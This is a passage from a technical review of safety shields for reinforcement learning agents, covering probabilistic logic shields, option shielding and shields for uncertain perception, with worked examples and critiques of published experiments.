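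Replacing the oracle's true masks with predicted ones lowers the agent's score from 48.8 to 43.2, a drop of 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2% because they compare 43.2 with the 43.9 of unmasked training. With predicted masks, the agent therefore ends up no better than one that never had a mask. The benefits are that training avoids valid action suppression and that an engineer can inspect and correct the list of predicted valid actions.

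The classifier was right about 99% of the time, but one that always answered "invalid" would be right more than 80% of the time, because only 5 to 8 of the 43 actions are typically valid. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy would mean at least one error in the mask in about 35% of states. That error rate is tolerable in Craftax but would be far too high for a mask that keeps a robot off the stairs.

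Training with oracle masks did not make the classifier more accurate. Agents trained with the same loss but no mask predicted validity equally well and performed about as well with predicted masks. The masked agents learned faster early on, but they trained only with correct masks, so their training did not include the errors found in predicted ones. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest training a separate policy that uses predicted masks from the start.

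They think the most promising use is in robots that train in a simulator, where it is easy to compute which actions are valid, and then run on real hardware without that information. Their experiments do not yet support this use, because none of the agents had to recognise objects, such as a staircase, from pixels. In Craftax, each observation is a list of 8,268 numbers that directly encode what is on the nearby tiles and what the player is carrying, so the classifier only had to learn which combinations of these facts make an action valid.

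## Weighting actions by their probability of being safe

An action mask either allows or blocks each action, but a neural network that reads symbols from an image usually outputs probabilities. Rounding these to 0 or 1 discards how certain the network was. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) keeps the probabilities and uses them to make risky actions less likely without removing those actions. In Han and colleagues' Sudoku tests, this soft shield had more violations than a learned hard mask.

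### From sensor readings to action probabilities

The shield is a program in ProbLog, a logic language in which facts and rules can have probabilities. A simplified version of Yang and colleagues' example for a car has three lines:

1. There is an obstacle in front with probability 0.8.
2. If there is an obstacle in front and the car accelerates, it crashes with probability 0.9.
3. The car is safe if it does not crash.

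A neural sensor supplies the number in the first line and updates it with every image. The engineer writes the other two lines. Accelerating causes a crash with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it is safe with probability 0.28. Braking is safe with probability 1 because no rule connects it to a crash.

The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

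π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) = Σ π(b | s) P(safe | s, b), summing over all actions b, is the chance that the original policy takes a safe step.

Suppose the policy assigns probability 0.9 to an action that is safe with probability 0.1, and probability 0.1 to an action that is certain to be safe. The chance of a safe step is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. After weighting, the risky action has a probability of 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47 and the safe one 0.53. The chance of a safe step rises to 0.57, but the agent still takes the risky action almost half the time.

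Multiplying an action's probability by P(safe | s, a) has the same effect as adding log P(safe | s, a) to its logit. A safety probability of 0.1 lowers the logit by 2.3, and a safety probability of 0 lowers it to −∞, as an action mask does. A hard mask is therefore the special case in which every safety probability is 0 or 1.

Yang and colleagues prove that weighting never lowers the chance of a safe step, as measured by the shield's own probabilities. The gain equals the variance of the actions' safety probabilities under the policy, divided by their mean. If every action has a 50% chance of being safe, the variance is zero and the shield leaves the policy unchanged.

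### A safety term in the training loss

Weighting alone does not stop the agent from learning to be reckless. If the risky action earns more reward, training can raise its original probability from 0.9 to 0.999. The shielded policy then takes it 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore add a loss for each state,

L = −log P_π⁺(safe | s),

with a weight α. The loss is 0 for a policy that is surely safe and 0.56 for the shielded policy in the example. Its gradient there lowers the risky action's logit and raises the safe one's by the same amount. The agent does not have to try the risky action to get this signal, because the program computes the safety of all actions in the current state. The published gradient formula has a sign error, however. It subtracts α∇log P_π⁺(safe | s) from the reward gradient, which would make an agent that maximises its objective less safe, so an implementation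 needs a plus sign.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) adds the same term to the Q-learning loss, so the method is not limited to policy gradients.

### Soft and hard blocking

A soft shield has no stuck states as long as the policy can choose at least one action with a nonzero probability of being safe. If every action the policy can choose has a safety probability of 0, the formula divides by zero, as it does when a hard mask blocks them all. A soft shield also lets the agent recover when the shield underestimates how safe an action is, because the agent can still try that action occasionally.

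A soft shield does not limit the risk at any single step. On the ramp in the staircase example, turning back has a risk of 0.11 and going on has a risk of 0.55. If the policy gives both actions equal probability, a soft shield based on these risks still lets the robot go on 34% of the time. Chatterji and Acar state that the shield makes the agent safer in expectation but guarantees nothing for each step.

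*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares soft and hard blocking within one system. The agent has a budget for the total cost of an episode, and a network predicts the cost each action will lead to. The soft version multiplies an action's weight by e^(−x), where x is the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. With 3 units left and a predicted cost of 5, the factor is e^(−2), or 0.14. The hard version removes every action whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, and if none remains, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The two versions achieved similar reward and cost in most environments. Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft version because a small prediction error near the limit cannot suddenly forbid an action.

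That argument is weaker when a single violation would be catastrophic. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints for such cases, and soft ones for simulators, preferences and recoverable violations. It also recommends using soft penalties in training and a hard filter in operation. But a policy trained without the hard filter may perform badly once it is added, as Brorholt and colleagues found when they added a shield only after training. A designer can avoid switching from soft penalties to a hard filter by setting every safety probability below a threshold to 0 from the start of training and weighting only the remaining actions.

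### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested their shield with PPO on three games that the agent sees as small greyscale images. In Stars, the agent must collect stars on a 15×15 grid without entering a fire. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, the car must stay off the grass. The sensors were convolutional networks that detected whether fire or grass was next to the agent. They were pretrained on 2,000 or 3,000 images and then frozen.

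The baselines were PPO without a shield, VSRL, and a variant of VSRL that has a small probability of accepting any action. VSRL is Hunt and colleagues' hard shield, which used the same sensors and rules but rounded each reading to 0 or 1. The table gives the return and the number of violations after 600,000 steps, averaged over five runs. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs by task.

| Task | PPO | Hard shield | Hard shield with exceptions | Soft shield |
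|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.68 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.01 |
| Stars, random action effects | 0.50 / 0.89 | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smooth track | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
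| Car Racing, winding track | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.74 / 0.17 |

The soft shield had the fewest violations, or tied for the fewest, in every task but the first, where the difference was negligible. Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding the readings harms safety, but their other results do not support this. Over the six tasks, the hard shield's violations averaged 0.58 with perfect sensors, which need no rounding, and 0.55 with rounded readings.

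A more likely cause is the way the hard shield was trained. Its filter was applied when sampling actions but, incorrectly, not in the policy update, while the soft shield used the shielded policy in both. A fair test of soft against hard blocking would need a hard mask that is also applied in both.

Adding the safety term reduced violations on the smooth track in Car Racing from 0.58 to 0.21, which the formula does not explain. With perfect sensors and the game's fixed rules, the program gives the shielded policy a probability of 1 of being safe, so the term should be zero. The term may have been applied to the policy before shielding.

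The weight α worked best between 0.1 and 1. At α = 5, return was the lowest of all settings in every task, and violations were the highest in five of the six tasks. Giving more weight to the shield's safety estimates therefore did not reliably make the agent safer.

### Why the next action is not enough

In Car Racing, the rules depend only on whether there is grass beside the car, not on the car's speed, so they can allow an action that makes it impossible to stay on the track. Even with perfect sensors, PPO had more violations with the hard shield than without a shield.

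A program can look more than one step ahead, but its evaluation time grows quickly. In Pacman, a one-step program used 4 sensors and took 0.01 seconds to evaluate. A four-step program used 40 sensors and took 27 seconds, because the circuit compiled from it grew from 116 to 373,676 elements. Going from one step to three reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57. A multi-step program also has to describe how the surroundings may change, so it needs the environment model that the soft shield was meant to avoid.

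*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a learned world model to look further ahead. The shield still replaces unsafe actions, but Yang and colleagues' gradient is adapted so that the policy learns to avoid danger over many steps and no longer conflicts with the shield. In three robot navigation tasks with camera images, this roughly halved violations compared with a Lagrangian method, although the agent learned more slowly. A simple penalty for predicted costs did slightly better at first but became unstable in a run of 10 million steps, while the adapted gradient remained stable.

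### Shielding whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the weights to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next crossing". Each option has a rule for where it can start, a policy for the individual actions and a probability β(s) of ending in each state. The agent chooses an option, follows it until it ends, and then chooses again. Weighting options addresses cases such as accelerating towards a green light, which is safe at the time but may leave too little distance to stop when the light turns red.

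The safety of an option o is the expected product of the safety of its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · …],

where the expectation covers the different ways in which the option can unfold. Suppose an option takes three steps. In 70% of cases all three are surely safe, and in 30% their safety is 1, 0.9 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.45. The option is then safe with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.835, although a check of the first step alone would rate it as perfectly safe.

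Computing this expectation directly would require the transition probabilities. Ascari and colleagues instead train a safety critic, in much the same way as Q-learning trains its values. After each step from s to s′, the critic moves its estimate for s towards

P(safe | s, a) · [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P̂(safe | s′, o)].

The ProbLog program supplies the first factor. If the option continues, the target is this factor multiplied by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option. For example, a factor of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.5 give a target of 0.45. With a step size of 0.1, an old estimate of 0.80 then becomes 0.765. Ascari and colleagues prove that, if every option ends within N steps, N rounds of the exact calculation give the correct values from any starting point. The proof does not cover a neural critic that learns from samples.

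The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results, as it does for single actions. An option's safety does not depend on how often the agent chooses it, so data from any policy can train the critic, before or while the agent learns.

The tests used two maps in LogiCity, a simulated city. The agent had to reach a goal using four options, one for driving to the next crossing in each direction. In half of the episodes it was school time, and pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The larger map also had a military zone that was always off limits. On the smaller map, the car repeated its previous action 30% of the time, so braking or turning at the last moment could fail. Each method trained for 500,000 steps in ten runs.

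| Compared with | Map | Fewer violations, critic trained beforehand | Fewer violations, critic trained during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with options, no shield | large | nearly all | 87% |
| Lagrangian PPO with options | large | nearly all | 83% |
| Lagrangian PPO with options | small | 99% | 80% |
| PPO with options and penalties | small | 99% | 79% |
| One-step soft shield | small | 98% | 75% |

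On the large map, the one-step shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. The comparison with the one-step shield is most informative on the small map, because every method came close to the best route there. Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shield, because the one-step agent also had to learn without options.

The results for a critic trained beforehand suit an agent with a simulator, because without one the agent has to collect the critic's data in the real environment. In the tuning runs on the large map, the Lagrangian agent had about 770 violations, so a reduction of 83% would still leave around 130.

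Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules, noise-free sensors and ready-made options, and they tested only variants of one environment. The shield also affects only the choice of option, so it does not intervene if a pedestrian steps out halfway through one. It does not account for what happens after the option ends either, so an option that stops just before a dead end counts as safe.

Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities can also count the same uncertainty several times. Suppose sensor data indicate a 90% probability that an object beside the road is harmless, and the car passes it in five steps. If the steps' risks were independent, the option would be safe with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. But whether the object is harmless doesn't change between steps, so the correct probability is 0.9.

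### When the sensors are overconfident

The shield's output is only as reliable as the sensors' probabilities. A sensor is calibrated if, among the images where it reports an obstacle with probability 0.2, about 20% contain one. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups readings by confidence and averages the gaps between reported probabilities and actual frequencies. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that many experiments have found neural networks' probabilities to be poorly calibrated.

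Sensors can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Yang and colleagues' sensors were more than 99% accurate on 100 test images, but the paper does not report their calibration error.

Suppose an action carries a 40% risk but the sensor estimates it at 1%, and the policy chooses this action with probability 0.9 and a completely safe one with probability 0.1. The shield calculates a 99% chance of a safe step, while the true figure is 64%. A correct estimate would raise the true figure only to 66%, because weighting the risky action by 0.6 changes little. The error matters more in training, where the overconfident sensor reduces the safety loss from 0.41 to 0.009 and so almost removes the training signal to avoid the action.

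Wrong sensor readings can even make the shield harmful. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, one safe with probability 0.1 and the other certain to be safe. If the readings lead the program to rate them at 0.9 and 0.4, the shield lowers the true probability of a safe step from 0.55 to 0.38, while its estimate of that probability rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The proof that shielding never makes a policy less safe holds only for safety as estimated by the shield.

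This objection to soft shields is fair, but it also applies to a hard mask built on the same sensor. With a cut-off at 0.5, the mask would allow only the dangerous action, and the chance of a safe step would fall to 0.1. The mask also discards uncertainty that the sensor reports. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a 40% chance of fire in a neighbouring cell is rounded to 0, so the hard shield treats the cell as safe. A stricter cut-off would block that cell, but no cut-off helps when the sensor reports with high confidence that a burning cell is empty.

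Training the sensors through the logic program can make overconfidence worse. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) report that networks with reasoning shortcuts are overconfident about their symbols. The BEARS method made networks less certain about the affected symbols without labels for them. If a soft shield's safety loss could change the sensors, the easiest way to reduce it would be to make them never detect obstacles. Yang and colleagues avoid this by freezing the sensors before the agent starts to learn.

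Even with calibrated sensors, the program can compute the wrong probability, because ProbLog treats its basic facts as independent. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) points out that a fixed program of this kind cannot represent many dependencies, however good the network is. Suppose there is exactly one ghost, equally likely to be to the left or in front. The sensor correctly reports 0.5 for each cell, but the program calculates a 0.25 probability that both cells are empty. If standing next to a ghost is always fatal, staying put is never safe, but the shield gives it a 25% chance of being safe. The engineer can fix this case by replacing the two facts with a single choice between "left" and "front". For unanticipated errors, a measured bound on the sensor's mistakes is more useful than the probabilities it reports, which is why Scarbro and colleagues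 build their shield on calibrated sets of possible states.

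## Blocking actions when the true state is uncertain

A shield needs the agent's state as input, but a camera image often fits several states. For example, the cleaning robot may be at a T-junction where one branch ends at a staircase. The building has two such junctions that look alike, but the stairs are on the right at one and on the left at the other. If the shield uses the more likely junction and the robot is at the other one, it allows the robot to drive down the stairs. A shield can avoid this by accounting for every state the robot might be in, and researchers have built such shields using sets of states or ranges of probabilities.

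### Tracking every possible state

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but does not see the state itself. The agent's belief is the probability of each state, given everything it has done and observed. The support of the belief is the set of states with nonzero probability.

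Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use only the support. At each step, their system does the following:

1. It replaces each state in the set with all the states that the last action could lead to.
2. It deletes the states that could not have produced the new observation.
3. It allows an action only if every set that could result belongs to the winning region.

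The winning region here consists of sets of states, because checking each state separately is not enough. Suppose a one-way door leads to either junction A or junction B, and the robot cannot tell which, even after going through. Each state looks safe on its own, since the robot could turn left at A and right at B, but neither turn is safe at both junctions. The set {A, B} is therefore outside the winning region, and the shield blocks the robot from going through the door.

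The shield is sound because the rule demands a zero probability of harm. Whether harm is possible depends on which states are possible and not on how probable they are, so two beliefs with the same support are either both safe or both unsafe. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), which supplies the algorithm for the winning region, stresses that the region's shape does not depend on transition probabilities or rewards. The engineer only has to list the transitions and observations that can occur. For a rule that merely forbids certain states, the list may contain extra transitions but must not omit a real one. (One sentence in Carr and colleagues' paper states this the wrong way round, although the definition beside it is correct.)

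Their shields also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach its goal. This requires an exact list of transitions, since a listed transition that cannot occur could make an unreachable goal look reachable. With an exact list, an agent that keeps trying every allowed action is guaranteed to reach its goal eventually, but not within any set time.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds. With REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, the unshielded agent broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes on average, while the shielded agent never broke it. When they switched the shield off abruptly partway through training, 1,867 violations followed, compared with 27 when they phased it out by applying it less and less often.

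In Obstacle, one of the worlds, the agent does not know exactly where it is. Moving south causes a crash from some of its possible positions but is the best move from the others. An unshielded DQN agent estimated the value of moving south at 784, higher than for any other direction, because the estimate averaged over all the possible positions. It moved south and crashed. When only the dangerous positions were possible, its estimate for the same move was −456.

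In Obstacle, a shielded agent that saw only the raw observations did better than an unshielded agent that received the set of possible states and the list of allowed actions as inputs but was free to ignore them.

### Why the support-based shield is often too strict

A state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 restricts the agent as much as one with a probability of 49%. In Refuel, another of the six worlds, a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy, and its movements are uncertain. The shield sends it back to recharge whenever bad luck could leave it stranded. In episodes of fewer than 13 steps, the shielded rover never reached its goal, while an unshielded one often did by taking the risk. This disadvantage faded in longer episodes.

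Detector errors make the problem much worse. If the detector outputs a label that is impossible in the true state according to the model, step 2 removes the true state from the set of possible states, and the shield then checks actions only against states the agent is not in. To prevent this, the engineer has to include every possible misreading in the model. But a neural network may occasionally output almost any label in almost any state. If the model allows for all these misreadings, an observation rules out hardly any states, and the set keeps growing until no action is safe in every state it contains.

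Sometimes the agent can narrow down the set of states it might be in. In Evade, where it must escape from a faster robot, it can use a step to scan the whole grid. A shield for uncertain states is useful only if the agent has such an action or can at least stop safely.

The number of sets also limits the method. Obstacle has 37 states, which can form 2³⁷ sets, or about 137 billion. Most never occur, and Carr and colleagues computed each shield in 2 to 167 seconds for worlds with up to 5,976 states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the computation manageable by building smaller shields that limit the size of the set.

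### Prediction sets

Scarbro and colleagues accept a small chance that the true state is missing from the set. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a classifier's single answer into a set of answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the calibration step, which needs n labelled images that the network did not see in training:

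1. Give each calibration image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true class. A high score means a bad mistake.
2. Choose an error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new image, put every class with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

With 825 calibration images and α = 0.05, q is the 785th lowest score. If q is 0.80, the set contains every class to which the network assigns a probability of at least 20%. An image with class probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15% gets a set containing the first two classes.

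If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 826 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true class whenever the score is among the lowest 785, which has a probability of 785/826, or just over 95%. This guarantee holds for any network, but a poor one produces sets too large to be useful.

The 95% is an average over all images. If 4% of them show the top of the stairs, the sets could be wrong for every one of those and still meet the target. The true coverage also varies with the calibration sample. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%, it typically lies between 88% and 92%.

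The conformal shield allows an action only if a shield for exact perception allows it in every state in the set. This can create stuck states that would not arise with exact perception. For example, a vehicle may have to steer right at the left edge of a taxiway and left at the right edge. If the set contains both positions, the shield blocks every action, even though each position has a safe action.

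### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield in simulation, using a small wheeled robot in place of an aircraft that has to follow the centreline of a taxiway. They collected 5,500 camera images, used 60% to train the perception network and 15% to calibrate it, and kept the rest for validation and testing. The network estimates the vehicle's distance from the centreline, divided into five ranges, and its heading, divided into three, which gives 15 states. In each state the vehicle can go straight, left or right, and it fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

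The shield looked five steps ahead and allowed actions with a risk of at most 10%, 20% or 30%. The coverage target was 95%, 99% or 99.5%. A model checker then computed how often runs of up to 30 steps would fail, get stuck or succeed.

Higher coverage reduced failures but led to more stuck states, because the sets became larger. With a target of 95%, the vehicle rarely got stuck and succeeded more often than with a shield that used only the network's single best answer. With the two higher targets, it got stuck so often that it succeeded less often. The shield for exact perception left at least one action in every state, so imperfect perception caused all the stuck states in this study.

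Scarbro and Mangal (2026) later measured the tradeoff between failing and getting stuck in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They used the same simulated perception data with a different controller and runs of 20 steps. At 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of the runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95%, none got stuck but 75% failed. With an error rate of 5% per image, the chance of at least one error within 20 steps is 64% if the errors are independent. The measured failure rate was higher, perhaps because the test also varied the perception errors within their margins of uncertainty.

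*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a way to handle stuck states for a robot that must not spill a bottle. Its shield switches to a fallback controller whenever the predicted chance of a spill exceeds a limit. This limit is calibrated so that the probability of accepting a movement that would cause a spill is at most α. The method helps only if the fallback controller is safe in the robot's true state.

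### Calibration data from the wrong states

Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action has an acceptable risk in the true state. They have not established this guarantee, which would be modest anyway because it assumes perfect perception and the safest possible behaviour afterwards. It requires calibration data that contain states in the same proportions as the shielded agent visits them. Their theory starts from data that an unshielded agent collects by acting at random, and in the taxiing study they placed the robot at random positions. A shielded agent visits the 15 states with different frequencies, so its average coverage may be lower than the target.

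One proposal, left to future work, is to recalibrate repeatedly with data from the shielded agent. This has the same problem as recalibrating a detector after each policy update, because the calibration requires data from an agent whose behavior depends on the calibration.

Statisticians can also correct for the shift by giving more weight to calibration images that have become more common. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the ratio between the new and old distributions, which is needed to set these weights, is hard to evaluate in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data such as images. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee, because the new control policy may change the distribution of errors. The paper adds a correction for the size of that change.

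For a small state space, the best fix may be to calibrate each class separately, a variant that Angelopoulos and Bates describe for medical tests. Each true state gets its own limit q, and the set contains the true state with 95% probability in every state, however often the agent goes there. This takes more data. If the 825 calibration images were spread evenly, each state would have 55, which is enough for a target of 95%, but 99% needs at least 99 images per state, and 99.5% needs 199. With fewer, the position calculated in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, and every set has to contain all the states. The variant also assumes that the mix of images within each state stays the same. An agent that always drives along one edge of a distance range would violate this assumption.

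### Ranges of beliefs

Scarbro and Mangal use the agent's history and how likely each state is, both of which the prediction sets leave out. Their method assumes that the transition probabilities are known and estimates the perception errors from labelled data. For each true state, it counts how often the detector outputs each label and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the label's probability. Because the intervals describe each state separately, they stay valid when the agent changes its route.

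The shield then keeps a range of beliefs. After each action and observation, it computes the lowest and highest probability each state could have, given the old range and the error intervals. It allows an action if, for every belief in the range, the action is safe with probability at least β. An action is safe in a state if a shield for exact perception would allow it there.

The paper works through an example with two states that do not change. The current probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector now outputs a label that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state 1:

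b′ = b·w₁ / (b·w₁ + (1 − b)·w₂),

where b is the old probability and w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the label in the two states. The lowest result combines the lowest b and w₁ with the highest w₂:

0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.54.

The highest combines the opposite ends:

0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) = 27/31, or about 0.87.

An action that is safe only in state 1 passes a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would compute a single probability of 0.73 and allow the action at both thresholds.

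With more states, the exact range becomes too complicated to store because each step multiplies the number of its corners. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only a lower and an upper bound for each state and find the new bounds by linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints. Some constraints contain products of uncertain numbers, which are not linear, so they replace these products with linear limits that include every possible value. The result, which they call an envelope, contains the whole true range but can be wider. The shield may therefore block more actions than necessary, but it does not allow any that the exact range would rule out.

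The method comes with a guarantee for whole runs. Suppose the agent starts in a safe region, and an action that the exact shield allows keeps it there with a probability of at least γ. The agent then stays in the region for H steps with a probability of at least

(βγ)^H.

At each step, the allowed action is safe with probability at least β and then keeps the agent in the region with probability at least γ. Multiplying these probabilities over H steps gives a lower bound of (βγ)^H on the probability of staying safe, which holds at the confidence level of the error intervals. For β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20, the bound is only about 0.36. With the same γ, guaranteeing 90% over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.995.

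The bound also assumes, like any POMDP, that the detector's errors at successive steps are independent once the state is known, which is often false for cameras. With the midpoint values above and an initial probability of 0.5, seeing the same label three times raises the probability of state 1 to 0.95. If all three images contain the same misleading reflection, the second and third add no information, and the probability should stay at 0.73. Wider intervals for the probability of a single error do not cover this case, because after one such error the next is almost certain.

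### Five shields on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields:

- **Current label** uses only the latest observation and estimated error rates.
- **Single belief** also uses the history, but with one estimate for each error rate.
- **Envelope** is the interval method described above.
- **Sampled beliefs** follows 500 beliefs from within the range. It is cheaper than the envelope but may miss the worst case.
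- **Support-based** is the shield of Carr and colleagues.

The benchmarks differ in how much an observation reveals. TaxiNet, a taxiing task with error rates from real perception data, has 16 states and 16 labels. CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, has 82 states and 82 labels. Obstacle has 50 states and 3 labels, and Refuel has 344 states and 29 labels. Both are modified versions of Carr and colleagues' worlds. The new version of Refuel also hides whether the agent has crashed and whether it has any fuel left.

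A DQN agent trained without a shield chose the actions, and the shield replaced each blocked action with a random allowed one. For each shield, the table shows the percentage of 200 runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, using the threshold β that led to the fewest failures. The remaining runs finished safely.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
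| Current label | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many sets |

In CartPole, one observation almost identifies the state, and all the shields that could run did equally well. In TaxiNet, the support-based shield found no winning set and blocked nearly every run from the start. It got stuck even more often in Obstacle, though it had worked well in Carr and colleagues' version of that world. A likely reason is the added observation noise, which keeps the sets of possible states from shrinking.

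A 9% failure rate in the TaxiNet runs seems odd for a shield that blocks nearly every action. If the starting state was random, about 1 run in 16 would have begun in the failure state, which would explain most of these failures and the 1% to 2% failure rates in Obstacle and CartPole. The paper does not say whether any runs began in that state.

The envelope failed less often than the single belief in both tasks where it could run, but the evidence for its advantage in TaxiNet is weak. Raising its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 should have made it safer, yet its failure rate rose from 25.5% to 34%, so chance may account for differences of this size. In a separate TaxiNet test against an adversary that chose the most harmful error rates within the intervals, the best envelope setting failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, compared with 29.5% and 0.5% for the best single-belief setting.

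The order changes if the threshold is set to maximise safe runs. The single belief then finishes 63% of the TaxiNet runs safely, compared with 53% for the envelope. In Obstacle, the figures are 42% and 31%. In Refuel, the simplest shield does best by far, with 97% safe runs, 3% failures and no stuck runs. An engineer who can stop the system safely would choose the envelope for Obstacle, while one who cannot would do better with a single belief.

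The simpler shields are also faster. In TaxiNet, one decision took 9 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the envelope. The envelope would be barely fast enough for a robot that acts every 100 milliseconds, and TaxiNet is the smallest of the four tasks.

### Four shields and one belief

The cleaning robot is back at the T-junction, and its belief is 0.55 for junction A and 0.45 for junction B. Turning left is safe only at A, turning right is safe only at B, and turning back is safe at both. The robot's policy gives all three actions the same probability.

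- **Best-guess mask.** The mask of Han and colleagues treats the most probable state as the true one. It assumes junction A, so it blocks "right" and allows "left" and "turn back".
- **Soft shield.** The method of Yang and colleagues weights the three actions by 0.55, 0.45 and 1. Their probabilities become 0.275, 0.225 and 0.5.
- **Prediction set.** If the detector reports the same probabilities and the cut-off is 0.20, as in the calibration example, the set contains both junctions. Only "turn back" is safe in both.
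- **Belief threshold.** With β = 0.95, "left" and "right" fall far short, and only "turn back" passes.

The table also shows what happens if a door has closed behind the robot and it cannot turn back.

| Shield | Chance of a fall | Chance of a fall without "turn back" |
|---|---|---|
| Best-guess mask | 22.5% | 45% |
| Soft shield | 24.75% | 49.5% |
| Prediction set | 0 | stuck |
| Belief threshold | 0 | stuck |

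The soft shield does slightly worse than the best guess here because it still sometimes picks the less likely junction. If stopping is not an option, a stuck robot must take its least risky action, turning left, which has a 45% chance of a fall. The prediction set and the threshold protect the robot only if they also keep it from going through the door while it is unsure.

These two shields can also give different results. If a second observation changes the belief to 0.85 for A and 0.15 for B, the prediction set excludes junction B, so its shield allows the robot to turn left with a 15% risk, while the threshold shield still blocks the turn. If the belief is 0.97 for A and 0.03 for B, both allow the turn. The support-based shield would still block it until an observation ruled out junction B completely.
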